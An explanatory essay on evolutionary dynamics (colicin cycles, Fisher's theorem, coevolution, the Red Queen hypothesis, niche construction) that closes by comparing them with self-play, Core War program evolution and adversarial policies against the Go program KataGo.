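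Bacteria that poison one another may go through a repeating cycle, whereas hawks and doves settle at a mixture and trees replace bushes for good. Some strains of *E. coli* release colicins, which are proteins that kill other *E. coli*, and protect themselves with an antidote. Making either one slows growth. In a population that makes neither, a strain with both can kill its competitors and spread. Once only immune bacteria are left, the toxin no longer kills anything, so a mutant that keeps the antidote but drops the toxin grows faster and takes over. Without the toxin around, the antidote is useless, so bacteria that drop it outgrow the rest. The population is then as vulnerable to a toxin producer as it was at the start.

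The cycle requires *E. coli* that are sensitive to the toxin to grow fastest, resistant ones more slowly, and producers slowest. *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains* (2023) reports this ranking in all three growth media tested, with statistically significant differences between every pair of strains.

The ranking alone doesn't guarantee a cycle. *Spatial structure*, a 2026 review of microbial communities, explains that in a well-mixed liquid, toxin producers seldom do well when rare. The toxin drifts away and helps every strain that is immune to it, while only the producers bear the burden of making it. On an agar plate, the toxin stays close to the producers, so they can grow into the space it clears. The three strains can then keep displacing one another from patch to patch without any of them disappearing.

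### Fisher's theorem and the deterioration of the environment

Fisher also made the best-known claim that selection raises fitness. According to his fundamental theorem of natural selection, selection directly changes a population's average fitness by an amount equal to the genetic variance in fitness. (In a sexual species, only the additive variance counts, which comes from genes whose effects add up.) This direct effect is only part of the total change in average fitness, and, as in the Price equation, it is never negative.

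Fisher called the rest of the change the "deterioration of the environment". According to *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017), biologists long ignored this part and took the theorem to mean that average fitness always rises. Decades later, simple models showed that average fitness can fall, and many concluded that the theorem was wrong. Price went back to Fisher's derivation and found it correct for the partial change it describes.

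Kokko writes the split as follows. W̄ is the mean fitness of the old population, W̄′ that of the new one, and the letter after the bar is the environment in which each is measured:

W̄′|E′ − W̄|E = (W̄′|E − W̄|E) + (W̄′|E′ − W̄′|E)

The first bracket compares the two populations in the old environment, and this is what Fisher's theorem covers. The second bracket gives the effect of moving the new population into the environment that now exists.

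The hawk-dove game illustrates both brackets. When 20% of the animals are hawks, a hawk earns 1.4 and a dove earns 0.8, so the variance in payoff is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6² = 0.0576. The share of hawks, h, rises at a rate of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.096, and each hawk that replaces a dove earns 0.6 more. With payoffs held constant, the average therefore rises at a rate of 0.096 × 0.6 = 0.0576, which equals the variance, as the theorem states. But the extra hawks also reduce payoffs, by 3 per unit of h for hawks and by 1 for doves. This lowers the average at a rate of 0.1344, so overall it falls at a rate of 0.0768.

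"Deterioration" sounds like it must mean a worsening climate, and Kokko recalls reviewers who objected that conditions should improve as often as they decline. She replies that rivals are part of the environment. An animal's environment would improve if inferior competitors spread, but that rarely happens.

Over long periods, the two brackets have to nearly cancel. Biologists often measure a population's fitness by its growth rate, and they don't think sharks, for example, multiply faster today than they did in the Triassic. Growth rates can't keep rising, because a population that grew by just 1% per generation would be more than 10⁴³ times larger after 10,000 generations.

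Kokko illustrates the cancellation with a million bacteria of an ancestral strain and a million of an evolved strain that is 70% fitter, in a place that holds only two million. By the end of a trial, the ancestors have declined to 740,740 and the evolved strain has grown to 1,259,260, which is 1.7 times as many. Eventually the ancestors disappear. From then on, each evolved bacterium leaves one descendant on average, so an observer who arrives then will measure a fitness of 1.

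The 70% comes from a real experiment, in which *E. coli* evolved in flasks for 73,500 generations before the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted it. Each day, the researchers transfer 1% of the bacteria to fresh medium, and they keep frozen samples of earlier generations that they can thaw and test. After 20,000 generations, the evolved bacteria generally outnumbered their ancestors at the end of a direct competition. But when grown separately, the evolved populations produced fewer cells than their ancestors, partly because the evolved cells were larger.

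Researchers still disagree about how much the theorem matters. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* describes a consensus among mathematical population geneticists that the theorem is true but has no known biological significance, because it leaves out part of the change. Gardner thinks this omission makes the theorem useful, since the part due to selection indicates which types will spread. The hawk-dove game supports him, because hawks increase when they make up less than half the population, whereas they would die out at any frequency if selection maximised the average payoff.

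### An arms race between two species

Fisher expected other species to cause much of the deterioration in an organism's environment. As an organism becomes fitter, he wrote, "so will its enemies and competitors". *Coevolution* is evolution in which two or more species change the selection acting on one another.

Lande's equation can describe a simple case. In the earlier example, one population with a heritable variance of 0.4 approached a fixed optimum. Now let there be two such populations, with mean traits z̄₁ and z̄₂, and place the optimum of each 2 units above the mean of the other. The trait could be running speed in a predator and its prey, if each does best when it is somewhat faster than the other. The changes per generation are:

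Δz̄₁ = 0.04(z̄₂ + 2 − z̄₁)

Δz̄₂ = 0.04(z̄₁ + 2 − z̄₂)

If both means start at 10, each species evolves like the single population whose optimum always lay 2 above its own mean. Both means rise by 0.08 per generation, but the optima rise just as fast, so after 100 generations the means are at 18 and the optima at 20. Each population's fitness stays at 82% of what it would be if its mean were at the optimum.

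If the second species begins 1 unit ahead, its lead shrinks by 8% per generation, because the first species is further from its optimum and moves faster. With a 1-unit lead, the first moves 0.12 units in a generation and the second moves 0.04. A difference in heritable variation produces a lasting gap. If the second species has half as much heritable variation as the first, it falls behind until it is 2/3 of a unit below, and then the two move at the same speed. The first species stays at 91% of its maximum fitness and the second at 70%.

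Speed has costs, so no species can keep evolving to be faster forever. Suppose these costs subtract (z̄ − 10)²/80 from the logarithm of each species' mean fitness. With equal variation, both species evolve more and more slowly and stop at z̄ = 18, where the cost of a further increase equals the benefit. Each species then has 55% lower mean fitness than at the start.

Parasite and host genotypes can instead rise and fall in cycles. In *Host–parasite coevolution*, Lively and Wade (2022) model four genotypes in each species, where a parasite can hide from a host's immune system only if their genotypes match. In their simplest case, parasites that don't match die. If 40% of hosts are type A and the other three types make up 20% each, a type A parasite has a fitness of 0.4 and every other parasite has 0.2. Type A parasites therefore become more common, which puts type A hosts at a disadvantage.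 As those hosts become rarer, type A parasites decline too.

Lively and Wade apply the Price equation to hosts and parasites together and find that selection on each species appears in the other's equation as a deterioration of the environment. In a simulation of 200 generations, this deterioration periodically exceeded the gains from selection, so average fitness fell for part of each cycle. The environment deteriorates in this model because the species are enemies. When Lively and Wade changed the model so that the smaller organism helped its host, each species' evolution improved conditions for the other, the oscillations stopped, and the matching types took over.

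### The Red Queen hypothesis

Leigh Van Valen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Chicago, proposed in 1973 that whole ecosystems work somewhat like the arms race. He started from the fossil record, where the probability of extinction within any given group of organisms seemed to stay about the same through time. A lineage that had survived for 50 million years would then be as likely to disappear in the next million as one that had survived for five million. This is surprising if species gradually adapt to a fixed environment, because older lineages should be safer.

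Solé (2022), in *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*, summarises Van Valen's explanation. Species are connected in ecological networks and evolve in response to one another, so when one improves, conditions worsen for others, and none becomes safer in the long run. Van Valen named the idea after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can just to stay where she is.

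The hypothesis predicts a constant extinction risk, but other causes could produce one too. If volcanic eruptions and changes in sea level killed off lineages regardless of their age, old lineages would also be no safer than young ones. Extinction rates alone therefore can't settle the long dispute over whether competition between organisms or physical change drives evolution on this scale. The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* places Van Valen's paper in that dispute.

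Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, question the mechanism itself. They built an evolutionary game with three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a very small minority of the possible outcomes. They also argue that species can cooperate and make an ecosystem more productive, which creates more resources, so one species' gain need not be another's loss. This is a serious objection to the Red Queen as a law of nature, although the few outcomes in which all three species kept adapting could still be common among those that actually occur. The arms race with costs raises a similar doubt, because the two species coevolved and then stopped. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that enemies can evolve quickly enough to change the selection on each other.

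### An experiment with rotifers and algae

One laboratory experiment tested whether evolution in a prey species could change the numbers of the predator that was selecting it. Ecologists grew single-celled algae with rotifers, microscopic animals that eat them. Predator and prey numbers in such cultures rise and fall in cycles. The researchers suspected, and confirmed, that algae that are harder to eat are worse at competing with other algae. They then grew some cultures with a single clone of algae, which left no genetic variation for selection to act on, and others with several clones.

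With a single clone, the cycles were short, and rotifers peaked about a quarter of a cycle after algae. This is the usual pattern, because predators keep multiplying for a while after their food begins to run out. With several clones, the cycles were long, and the two species peaked almost half a cycle apart, so rotifers were most numerous when algae were scarcest. A mathematical model had predicted both results.

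The trade-off explains the difference. When rotifers are plentiful, they eat the poorly defended algae and leave the well-defended ones, which multiply while the rotifers starve. When rotifers are scarce, defence is a disadvantage, so the better competitors return and feed the next generation of rotifers. The number of rotifers therefore determines which algae selection favours, which in turn affects how many rotifers there will be.

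The two kinds of culture differed in the algae's ability to evolve, so the experiment is good evidence that evolution changed the cycles. It doesn't demonstrate an open-ended arms race, because the algae evolved through changes in the proportions of existing clones, without depending on new mutations, and the researchers didn't vary the rotifers' ability to evolve. Later work with a similar system found that the form of the trade-off strongly affects the dynamics, so knowing that predators and prey affect each other's selection isn't enough to predict how their numbers will change.

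### Measuring progress when the landscape moves

When gradient descent runs on a fixed loss with small enough steps, the loss never rises, so a researcher can plot it to track training progress. Mean fitness can't be used to track progress this way under frequency-dependent selection, since it fell throughout the spread of hawks.

Sometimes there is another quantity that selection never reduces. In the hawk-dove game, if h is the fraction of hawks, h(1 − h) rises from either side to its maximum of 0.25 at the half-and-half mix. But it measures how evenly the population is divided between the two types and doesn't measure how well the animals are doing.

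With three types there may be no such quantity at all. A rough model of the toxin cycle is the game of rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If t, s and r are the fractions of toxin producers, sensitive bacteria and resistant bacteria, their growth rates are:

- toxin producers: s − r
- sensitive bacteria: r − t
- resistant bacteria: t − s

In a population with 60% producers, 20% resistant bacteria and 20% sensitive bacteria, the resistant bacteria grow at a rate of 0.4 and the sensitive ones shrink at the same rate. The average growth rate is zero for this mixture and every other. Under the replicator equation, the population follows a closed loop, repeatedly returning to 60%, 20% and 20%. No quantity that depends only on the three fractions can increase all the way round the loop, because it has to return to its starting value when they do.

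Convergence is no longer guaranteed either, and can depend on small changes to the model. If a win is worth more than a loss costs, the same population spirals in towards equal thirds; if it is worth less, the swings get larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes simulations by Nowak and May of the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where individuals play only against their neighbours. With some payoffs, everyone ends up defecting, while with others, cooperators and defectors keep invading each other's territory and the pattern never settles.

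A more basic problem with the two-species race is that the comparison between ancestors and descendants depends on the environment used. In the environment of generation 100, that generation's population is about 120 times as fit as its ancestors from generation 0 would be. In the environment of generation 0, where the optimum was 12, the descendants, with their mean of 18, would have a fifth of their ancestors' fitness. If each population is measured in its own environment, the two are equally fit.

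Comparing each generation only with the one before it can still give a false impression of progress. In the toxin cycle, producers replace sensitive bacteria, resistant bacteria replace producers, and sensitive bacteria replace resistant ones. An observer who tested each strain only against the one it had replaced would record three improvements in a row, even though the population had returned to sensitive bacteria.

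## Whether each generation makes the next generation's environment

A species' rivals are only part of its environment. Plants grow in soil that earthworms have worked over, and animals breathe oxygen that photosynthesis released. Examples like these suggest that natural selection produces its own environment, because each generation is a result of selection and makes the conditions that select the next. This claim combines three statements that need separate tests:

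- *Dependence*: The environment would be different if the earlier population had been different.
- *Selection*: The environment would also be different if earlier selection had not happened.
- *Persistence*: The change lasts long enough to affect which descendants reproduce.

A carcass changes the chemistry of the ground it rots in, so it passes the dependence test, but it probably fails the selection test because no animal's ancestors left more offspring by rotting in a particular way.

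The selection test is more useful if it removes only selection on the trait that causes the change, over a stated period. If it removed all selection since life began, there would be no animals, so even the carcass would pass the test.

### Lewontin's equations

Lewontin objected to a picture of evolution in which the environment sets problems and organisms solve them. If O stands for the organisms and E for their environment, that picture amounts to:

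dO/dt = f(O, E)

dE/dt = g(E)

Organisms change in response to their surroundings, while the surroundings follow their own rules. In his coupled equations of 1983, the first line stays the same and the second includes the organisms:

dE/dt = g(O, E)

He left f and g general. One simple choice for the environment, in steps of one generation, is:

E(t+1) = (1 − d)E(t) + bP(t) + X(t)

Here P(t) is how much the population builds, digs or excretes, b is the effect of each unit of that activity, X(t) is again the outside forces, and d is the fraction of the earlier effect that disappears each generation. If b is zero, the environment fails the dependence test. If d is 1, a generation's activity affects only the next generation's environment. If d is 0.05, half of an effect is left after about 14 generations, and if d is 0.01, after about 69. The equation can't show whether the environment passes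 the selection test, because that test concerns how P(t) came to have its value.

### Niche construction and ecological inheritance

Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman (1996), in *Niche Construction*, developed Lewontin's idea into a general account. They use "niche construction" for everything organisms do to create or destroy their own niches through "their metabolism, their activities, and their choices". This includes building nests and dams, producing waste and choosing a habitat. In Trappes's (2021) account of the definition, even moving to another place counts, because it changes the conditions the animal experiences.

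Their examples include pines that accumulate oils or litter and so make forest fires more likely. These trees have evolved resistance to fire, and the seeds of some species won't germinate without a fire.

*Ecological inheritance* is the passing of an altered environment to later generations. Odling-Smee and his co-authors explain it by comparing animals that differ in how much they pass on. A spider leaves no web to its offspring. A cuckoo chooses another species' nest for its egg, so its chick receives both genes and an environment from its parents. This environment has apparently favoured chicks that hatch early and throw the host's eggs out of the nest. Earthworms pass on soil that many generations of worms have altered, including some that were not direct ancestors of the worms now living in it.

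### Applying the tests

Spiders' webs have long affected selection on spiders, even though no spider inherits one. *Cyclosa* spiders, for example, build dummy spiders into their webs, which distract birds that would otherwise eat them. The web passes the selection test because selection shaped web-building, but it fails the persistence test because only the genes for building it pass from parent to offspring, so each generation makes this part of its environment for itself.

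Earthworm soil passes all three tests. Worms change the structure and chemistry of the soil by burrowing, dragging in organic material and leaving casts. According to *What's new about niche construction theory?*, an overview by supporters of the theory, these changes can last many generations. Earthworms have lived on land for millions of years, but they still have the physiology of the freshwater worms they evolved from. The soil they process lets them draw in water more easily, so they have needed to adapt less to dry land. Earlier selection on burrowing seems to have weakened later selection on physiology.

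Beaver dams also pass all three tests. Selection favoured genes for building dams, and beaver families often maintain a dam for decades, which can be much longer than a beaver's life. The dam changes the flow of the river, the cycling of nutrients and the plants nearby. A beaver born beside an old pond therefore faces different selection from one born beside a free-flowing stream, including on traits unrelated to building.

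Cyanobacteria changed the atmosphere by releasing oxygen as a waste product of photosynthesis, and this oxygen began to accumulate in the air more than two billion years ago. Selection favoured photosynthesis because it fed the bacteria, but that selection also changed the air. The new atmosphere has since affected selection on an enormous number of their descendants and other species. One generation of bacteria could not noticeably change the atmosphere for the next, so cyanobacteria made their descendants' environment only over a great many generations.

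Dairy farming gives the opposite result to the spider's web. All human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can. Those adults have *lactase persistence*, meaning their bodies keep producing lactase, the enzyme that breaks lactose down. The gene variants that cause it are more common in populations with a history of dairying.

The selection test depends on whether dairying began before the variants spread, because if the variants had spread first, farmers might have taken up milk because selection had already made them able to digest it. *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014) recounts that later analyses established that dairying came first, although biologists had long favoured the opposite order. No gene causes dairy farming. Earlier selection produced people who could learn to keep cattle, but it produced the same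 ability in people who never did, so it doesn't explain why only some populations had milk in their environment.

Dairying therefore passes the dependence test, and it passes the persistence test as long as people teach it to their children. At first it largely failed the selection test. Once lactase persistence became common, it may have led people to rely more on milk, and selection could then have helped shape the environment too.

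An asteroid impact fails the dependence test because no organism affected the asteroid's path, so the impact belongs to X in the equation. But the survivors' later environment was partly a product of evolution, because their food, predators and competitors depended on which other species had evolved and survived.

Bacteria can also create niches through their by-products. *What's new about niche construction theory?* cites San Roman and Wagner, who identified thousands of niches that bacteria could create by excreting nutrient-rich waste, even where the original environment was uniform. In one population of the long-term *E. coli* experiment, a lineage that grows well on glucose excretes acetate, and a second lineage lives partly on that acetate.

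In those flasks, the daily transfer to fresh medium dilutes both the bacteria and their remaining by-products a hundredfold. The bacteria then need six or seven doublings to recover their numbers, so by-products from the first few generations of the day can persist long enough to feed the later ones. Almost nothing carries over to the next day. The niche reappears daily because the bacteria make it again, much as spiders rebuild their webs.

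The selection test is unusually practical here because researchers can revive frozen ancestors. They can grow the ancestor and the evolved strain in separate flasks, remove the cells, and compare how well the by-product feeder grows in the remaining liquid from each. If it grows better in the liquid from the evolved strain, evolution has changed the environment.

| Case | Dependence | Selection | Persistence | Does each generation make the next one's environment? |
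| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver dam | Yes | Yes | Yes, often for decades | True |
| Earthworm soil | Yes | Yes | Yes, for many generations | True |
| Spider's web | Only through inherited genes | Yes | No | Partly true: each generation rebuilds it |
| Oxygen | Yes | Yes, as a by-product | Yes | Partly true: only over very many generations |
| Dairying | Yes | Largely no at first | Yes, while people teach it | Partly true: the practice came before the selection |
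| *E. coli* by-products | Yes | Yes, if evolved strains excrete more or different ones | Within a day | Partly true: the bacteria start again daily |
| Asteroid impact | No | No | The effects do | False |

### Delays and momentum

According to Odling-Smee and colleagues, earlier models of self-made environments dealt only with the genes that affect the constructing trait. To study what happens to other genes, they modeled one gene that affects how much organisms contribute to a resource and a second gene whose variants' fitness depends on how much has built up.

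Earthworms provide an example. One gene affects how much soil a worm processes, and another affects how much mucus it secretes. Suppose E is 0 in untouched soil and 1 in fully processed soil. A burrowing variant takes over the population in a single generation, and from then on the soil moves 5% of the remaining distance towards 1 each generation (b and d in the equation are both 0.05). To keep the arithmetic simple, each worm inherits one copy of each gene from one parent. A worm with the mucus variant M leaves this many offspring for each one left by a worm without it:

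1 + 0.2(E − 0.5)

In untouched soil, M worms leave 0.9 offspring for each one left by the others, and in fully processed soil they leave 1.1. The soil takes 14 generations to become more than half processed. Meanwhile, M falls from 50% of the population to 34%, even though every worm is already making the soil better for M. M returns to 50% around generation 33.

Now suppose the soil is fully processed and M has reached 80% when worms that don't process soil replace all the burrowers. The soil stays more than half processed for the next 14 generations, so M continues to spread and reaches 88% before it declines. Odling-Smee and colleagues call this evolutionary "momentum". It differs from momentum in Adam because selection on M always follows the current slope, although that slope still depends on soil that earlier worms processed.

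The delay can be permanent. If M had begun as a rare variant, chance might have removed it during its 14 generations of decline, before the soil favored it. Odling-Smee and colleagues also expect inertia, meaning that a population at a stable equilibrium may need more time or stronger selection to leave it.

The size of these effects depends on d. If d were 1, the soil would depend only on the previous generation's worms, and the 14-generation delay would shrink to one generation. In either case, a biologist can predict the next step from the present population and its soil, but not from the population alone, because worms with identical genes can face different selection depending on how long their ancestors have been digging.

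### Whether organism-made environments select more steadily

Weather varies regardless of what a bird needs, but a nest keeps the bird's eggs within a narrower range of temperatures. Laland, Odling-Smee and Endler (2017), in *Niche construction, sources of selection and trait coevolution*, therefore predicted that environments made by organisms would usually select more consistently than external ones. They place niche construction between ordinary natural selection and artificial selection, in which a breeder favours the same trait year after year.

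They contrast this consistency with selection on two species of Darwin's finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major. Peter and Rosemary Grant found that selection on body size and beak shape changed several times during their long study, and concluded that nobody could have predicted at the start what the birds would be like at the end.

In *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection* (2020), Clark, Deffner and colleagues tested the prediction on published selection gradients from wild populations. They used standardised gradients, which can be compared between species. A gradient of 0.2 means that relative fitness rises by 0.2 for each standard deviation increase in the trait.

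The gradients were divided into three groups by the source of selection. In the constructed group, organisms had made or chosen the source and kept it within bounds, as with a nest or a microhabitat. In the non-constructed group, organisms had little or no effect on the source. The mixed group had both kinds of influence. Two researchers classified the sources independently, without seeing the gradients, and agreed in nearly all cases. Laland says in *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different* that neither had published on niche construction before and that another co-author, John Endler, was a sceptic.

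| What they compared | Non-constructed gradients | Mixed | Constructed | Result for sources with some construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variation between years | 534 | 463 | 48 | Much less variation |
| Variation between places | 102 | 84 | 71 | Slightly less, with wide uncertainty |
| Average strength | 640 | 471 | 119 | Modestly weaker selection |

These counts come to 1,045 gradients for years, 257 for places and 1,230 for strength. The main results leave out a few borderline cases.

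The evidence is strongest for variation between years. If the selection gradients for a trait vary with a standard deviation of σ, two randomly chosen years differ by an average of 2σ/√π, about 1.13σ. This difference was smaller when organisms had constructed at least part of the source of selection. The 99% credible intervals (the ranges with a 99% probability of containing each group's value) did not overlap. When Clark and colleagues deliberately mislabelled a random 10% of the data, the 95% intervals still did not overlap in 98.3% of the simulations.

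The result for variation between places is less certain. It reversed when they used only studies with gradients of both kinds, although few studies qualified. When they cut the data on years down to the size of the data on places, the difference disappeared in 28% of trials. For average strength, the distribution for the non-constructed group partly overlapped with that for the mixed and constructed groups combined.

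The total for years is large, but it includes only 48 gradients from purely constructed cases, all from three studies of three species. The comparison therefore relies mainly on the mixed group. Clark and colleagues expected the mixed group's variation between years to fall between that of the other two groups, but it did not. They call their analysis "provisional rather than definitive".

The study's definitions also limit the result. It counted a source of selection as constructed only if organisms regulated it consistently, and as non-constructed if several species affected it inconsistently. Steadier selection from constructed sources is therefore not very surprising. The study is good evidence that selection is steadier from year to year in environments that an organism controls, but the result does not extend to every environment that organisms affect. The study excluded mate choice,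 and only eight gradients involved a new kind of construction, which Laland and colleagues expect to strengthen selection in some cases.

Steadier selection on one trait can also come with new selection on another. Laland and colleagues point out that a web helps a spider catch food but also exposes it to birds, and that a nest gives other animals something to steal or occupy. Clark and colleagues cite evidence of strong recent selection on humans, even though humans control their environment more than any other species. They suggest that niche construction may move selection from some traits to others without reducing it overall.

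### The dispute over niche construction theory

Both sides of the dispute agree that organisms change their environments. According to Uller and Helantera (2017), they disagree about whether this requires a change in evolutionary theory, and the disagreement has produced two literatures with limited and sometimes strained communication between them. Scott-Phillips and his co-authors tried to improve that communication by writing together. Laland argued for niche construction theory, and the other four were sceptics.

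The sceptics define evolution as a change in gene frequencies. On that definition, selection, genetic drift, mutation and migration are evolutionary processes, and niche construction is one of their many possible causes. Dairy farming made the ability to digest milk advantageous, just as a colder climate might make thick fur advantageous, and in both cases selection changes the gene frequencies. Biologists already had theories of coevolution, sexual selection and social behaviour, which all involve organisms changing one another's environments. The sceptics expect a new theory to predict something that existing theory couldn't explain, and they don't think niche construction theory has.

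They also doubt that niche construction makes environments suit organisms. Selection retains traits that increase reproduction, but no similar process filters all the effects organisms have on their surroundings. For example, parasites competing inside the same host can use up its resources so quickly that it dies sooner.

Richard Dawkins made a narrower objection to niche construction, a phrase he wrote "should be abandoned forthwith". He calls a beaver's dam an *extended phenotype*, an adaptation outside the animal's body, because beavers can differ genetically in how they build and genes for better dams leave more copies. Without heritable differences like these, a change to the environment may be important, but it isn't an adaptation. The oxygen from cyanobacteria would not qualify, since selection did not favour photosynthesis for its effect on the atmosphere.

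Laland replies that organisms change their environments less randomly than the climate does. Their genes and learning guide what they do, and animals whose activities usually harmed them would not survive for long. He accepts that harmful effects can still build up over generations. Unlike an independent change in climate, the changes organisms make also depend on how common those organisms are, which is why the models produce delays and momentum. Laland agrees that biologists could study this with standard theory, but complains that they often didn't because they treated niche construction as background. The sceptics answer that a useful change of emphasis is much less than the overhaul supporters have called for.

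Models by Silver and Di Paolo complicate Dawkins's condition. When organisms stay close to where they were born, those carrying a gene for niche construction often have other genes that do well in the altered environment. The constructing gene can then spread along with those genes, even if it has no direct advantage. This gene's effect on the environment feeds back on the population without being an adaptation.

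The comparison by Clark and colleagues came after this exchange, and Laland presents it partly as an answer to the sceptics' doubt that organisms change environments systematically. It answers part of that doubt, at least for regulated environments. But Laland acknowledges it doesn't prove that niche construction biases the direction of evolution. It also can't settle whether to call niche construction an evolutionary process, which is mostly a question of definition.

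Dawkins is a critic of niche construction theory, but his analysis of the beaver dam supports the claim that selection produces its own environment, because it traces the pond back to selection on genes. Dairying, a favourite example among the theory's supporters, is evidence against the claim. Laland values the example because earlier selection can't adequately explain why people began to farm milk.

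### The last generation's share

Even the beaver dam fails a stricter test, which removes only the previous generation's selection. Suppose that for one generation, a beaver's chances of reproducing don't depend on its genes. The covariance term in the Price equation is then zero for genetic differences in building. The beavers still build dams and their offspring still grow up beside ponds, so selection in the previous generation contributed nothing to that environment.

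When selection does act, one generation of it usually contributes little to the next generation's environment. In the example used for Lande's equation, selection raised the mean trait from 10 to 10.08. If the trait were the effort spent on building, and pond depth were proportional to it, that generation's selection would account for 0.8% of the new depth. If the optimum kept moving ahead of the population and the mean rose to 18 over 100 generations, selection during that period would account for 44% of the depth.

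To produce the next generation's environment, a generation's members only have to do something with a lasting effect. For selection in that generation to produce the environment, its members must also have heritable differences in what they do, those differences must be linked to reproduction, and the environment must change as a result. The rotifer cultures with several clones of algae came close to meeting these conditions, because selection quickly changed how edible the algae were, which affected the number of predators. In slower cases, such as dams and soil, the environment is mostly a product of selection over many earlier generations.

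The same distinction applies to a learner that collects its own data. An agent in a maze affects which corridors it sees even before training, when its parameters are random. After a thousand updates, its data reflect everything it has learned so far, but most of that data would probably be the same without the latest update.

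## Machine learners that generate their own tasks and opponents

An agent learning to run mazes affects which corridors it sees, but it can't add new ones. Other machine-learning systems produce more of their own environment. Some play against copies of themselves, some face obstacles that rival agents build, and a few write the tasks they train on. These systems resemble evolution more than pretraining on a fixed corpus does, although their designers still control much of the process.

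### Situations the learner visits

In on-policy reinforcement learning, an agent acts according to its current *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The training program records the agent's observations, actions and rewards, then adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. It then discards the record and collects a new one with the updated policy. Off-policy methods also learn from records that an older policy or a different agent produced.

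Suppose every maze has a junction. The right turn leads to a reward of 1, and the left turn leads to a room with two levers, one of which gives a reward of 5 and the other nothing. An agent that turns left 10% of the time and pulls levers at random visits the room 100 times in 1,000 attempts and gets an average reward of 2.5 per visit. It therefore learns to turn left, and once it does so 90% of the time, it collects nine times as much data about the levers.

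If the good lever gave a reward of only 1.5, a visit would yield 0.75 on average, which is less than the reward on the right. The agent might stop visiting the room before it learned which lever gives the reward, and never find the better route.

In both versions, the mazes stay the same even though the agent's data change. A policy with parameters θ earns the same average reward J(θ) no matter when in training the agent uses it, so J is a fixed function of the parameters. The results for gradient descent on a fixed loss therefore still apply.

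### Opponents made from earlier selves

*Self-play* means training against copies or earlier versions of the learner. The expected result now depends on two sets of parameters, θ for the learner and φ for its opponent. Each update moves θ in a direction that improves the learner's results against the current φ, and the updated θ then becomes the new φ. In a symmetrical game, a player wins as often as it loses against an exact copy, so a plot of its results against itself stays flat however much it improves. Similarly, two equally matched species in an arms race can both improve without either gaining on the other.

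DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi in 2017 by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a board position, suggests moves and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses those suggestions to examine possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. From these games, the network learns to predict the moves the search chose and the winner. The improved network then guides the search in later games.

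Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, point out that training also discarded strategies. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, rediscovered several *joseki*, standard move sequences that human experts play, and later dropped some of them. The chess openings that AlphaZero played most often also changed during training. Leibo and colleagues presume that the discarded strategies were weaker.

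Forgetting can also make a learner repeat the same sequence of strategies, like the bacteria in the toxin cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that trains only against its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. To prevent this, designers usually keep an archive of older versions as opponents.

Training against an archive of past versions changes a learner's best strategy. Suppose a learner has played rock and then paper. If it faces only its latest version, its best reply is scissors. If it faces rock and paper equally often, scissors wins half its games and loses half, while paper wins half and draws the rest, so the learner plays paper again. Once the archive holds one rock and three papers, scissors becomes the best reply. As the archive grows, the shares of rock, paper and scissors each approach one third, and no strategy has an advantage against that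 mix.

### Programs that evolve against their ancestors

In *Digital Red Queen*, named after Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an archive in Core War, a 1984 programming game. Players write short programs that share one computer memory, typically a ring of 8,000 cells with one instruction in each. A simulator runs one instruction from each program in turn. Programs can overwrite any cell, including their rivals' code, and a program loses when it runs an instruction that crashes it.

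Each run begins with one program. In every later round, the large language model GPT-4.1 mini writes new programs or modifies existing ones, and each candidate fights all earlier champions at once. The best candidate becomes the next champion and stays fixed. To keep the candidates varied, the algorithm sorts them by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they cover, and keeps the best of each kind. Evolution worked less well when Kumar and colleagues removed this step.

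A battle between N programs distributes N units of fitness evenly over its length, and the programs still running at each moment share the fitness distributed then. If one of two programs crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 units and the loser 0.5. A program's fitness therefore depends on which other programs are in memory.

The researchers first ran a single round against each of 294 programs that people had written, with 1,000 steps of evolution per run. For 283 of the 294, at least one evolved program won or tied. But an individual evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average, so most were specialists. (Programs that the language model wrote in one attempt, without evolution, beat 1.7%.)

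The experiment with several rounds began from 96 of the human-written programs, and the champions were tested against a set of 317. Champions from later rounds beat or tied more of this set. Because the human-written programs never changed, they provided a fixed standard, which two coevolving species lack. One program produced by the method beat 80% of its human-written opponents and tied another 4%.

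The comparison with a single round doesn't isolate the effect of changing opponents. Each round could start from all the earlier champions, so a late champion came from more search than a program from a single round. More search against one opponent might have produced only a better specialist, but the results described here don't show whether it would.

The champions of separate runs also came to perform more alike against the human-written programs, while their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. The tendency was weak, and they could detect it only by combining many runs. Changes in behaviour within each run also slowed over time. They partly expected this, because the newest champion makes up half of the opposition in the second round but only a tenth of it by round ten.

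Some champions formed rock-paper-scissors cycles. Training against up to ten past champions produced 77% fewer of these cycles than training against only the latest one. Champions still got better at beating human-written programs regardless of how many past champions they trained against, so cycling didn't prevent all progress.

### Weaknesses that self-play leaves

A learner can do well against every version of itself and still lose to a strategy that none of those versions would try. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for such strategies against KataGo, a very strong Go program trained largely by self-play. They kept KataGo fixed and trained a second program only to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateur players could beat the attacker.

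The adversary's best-known method is to let KataGo form a ring of connected stones and then surround the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. A strong human player learned to win with this method without a computer's help.

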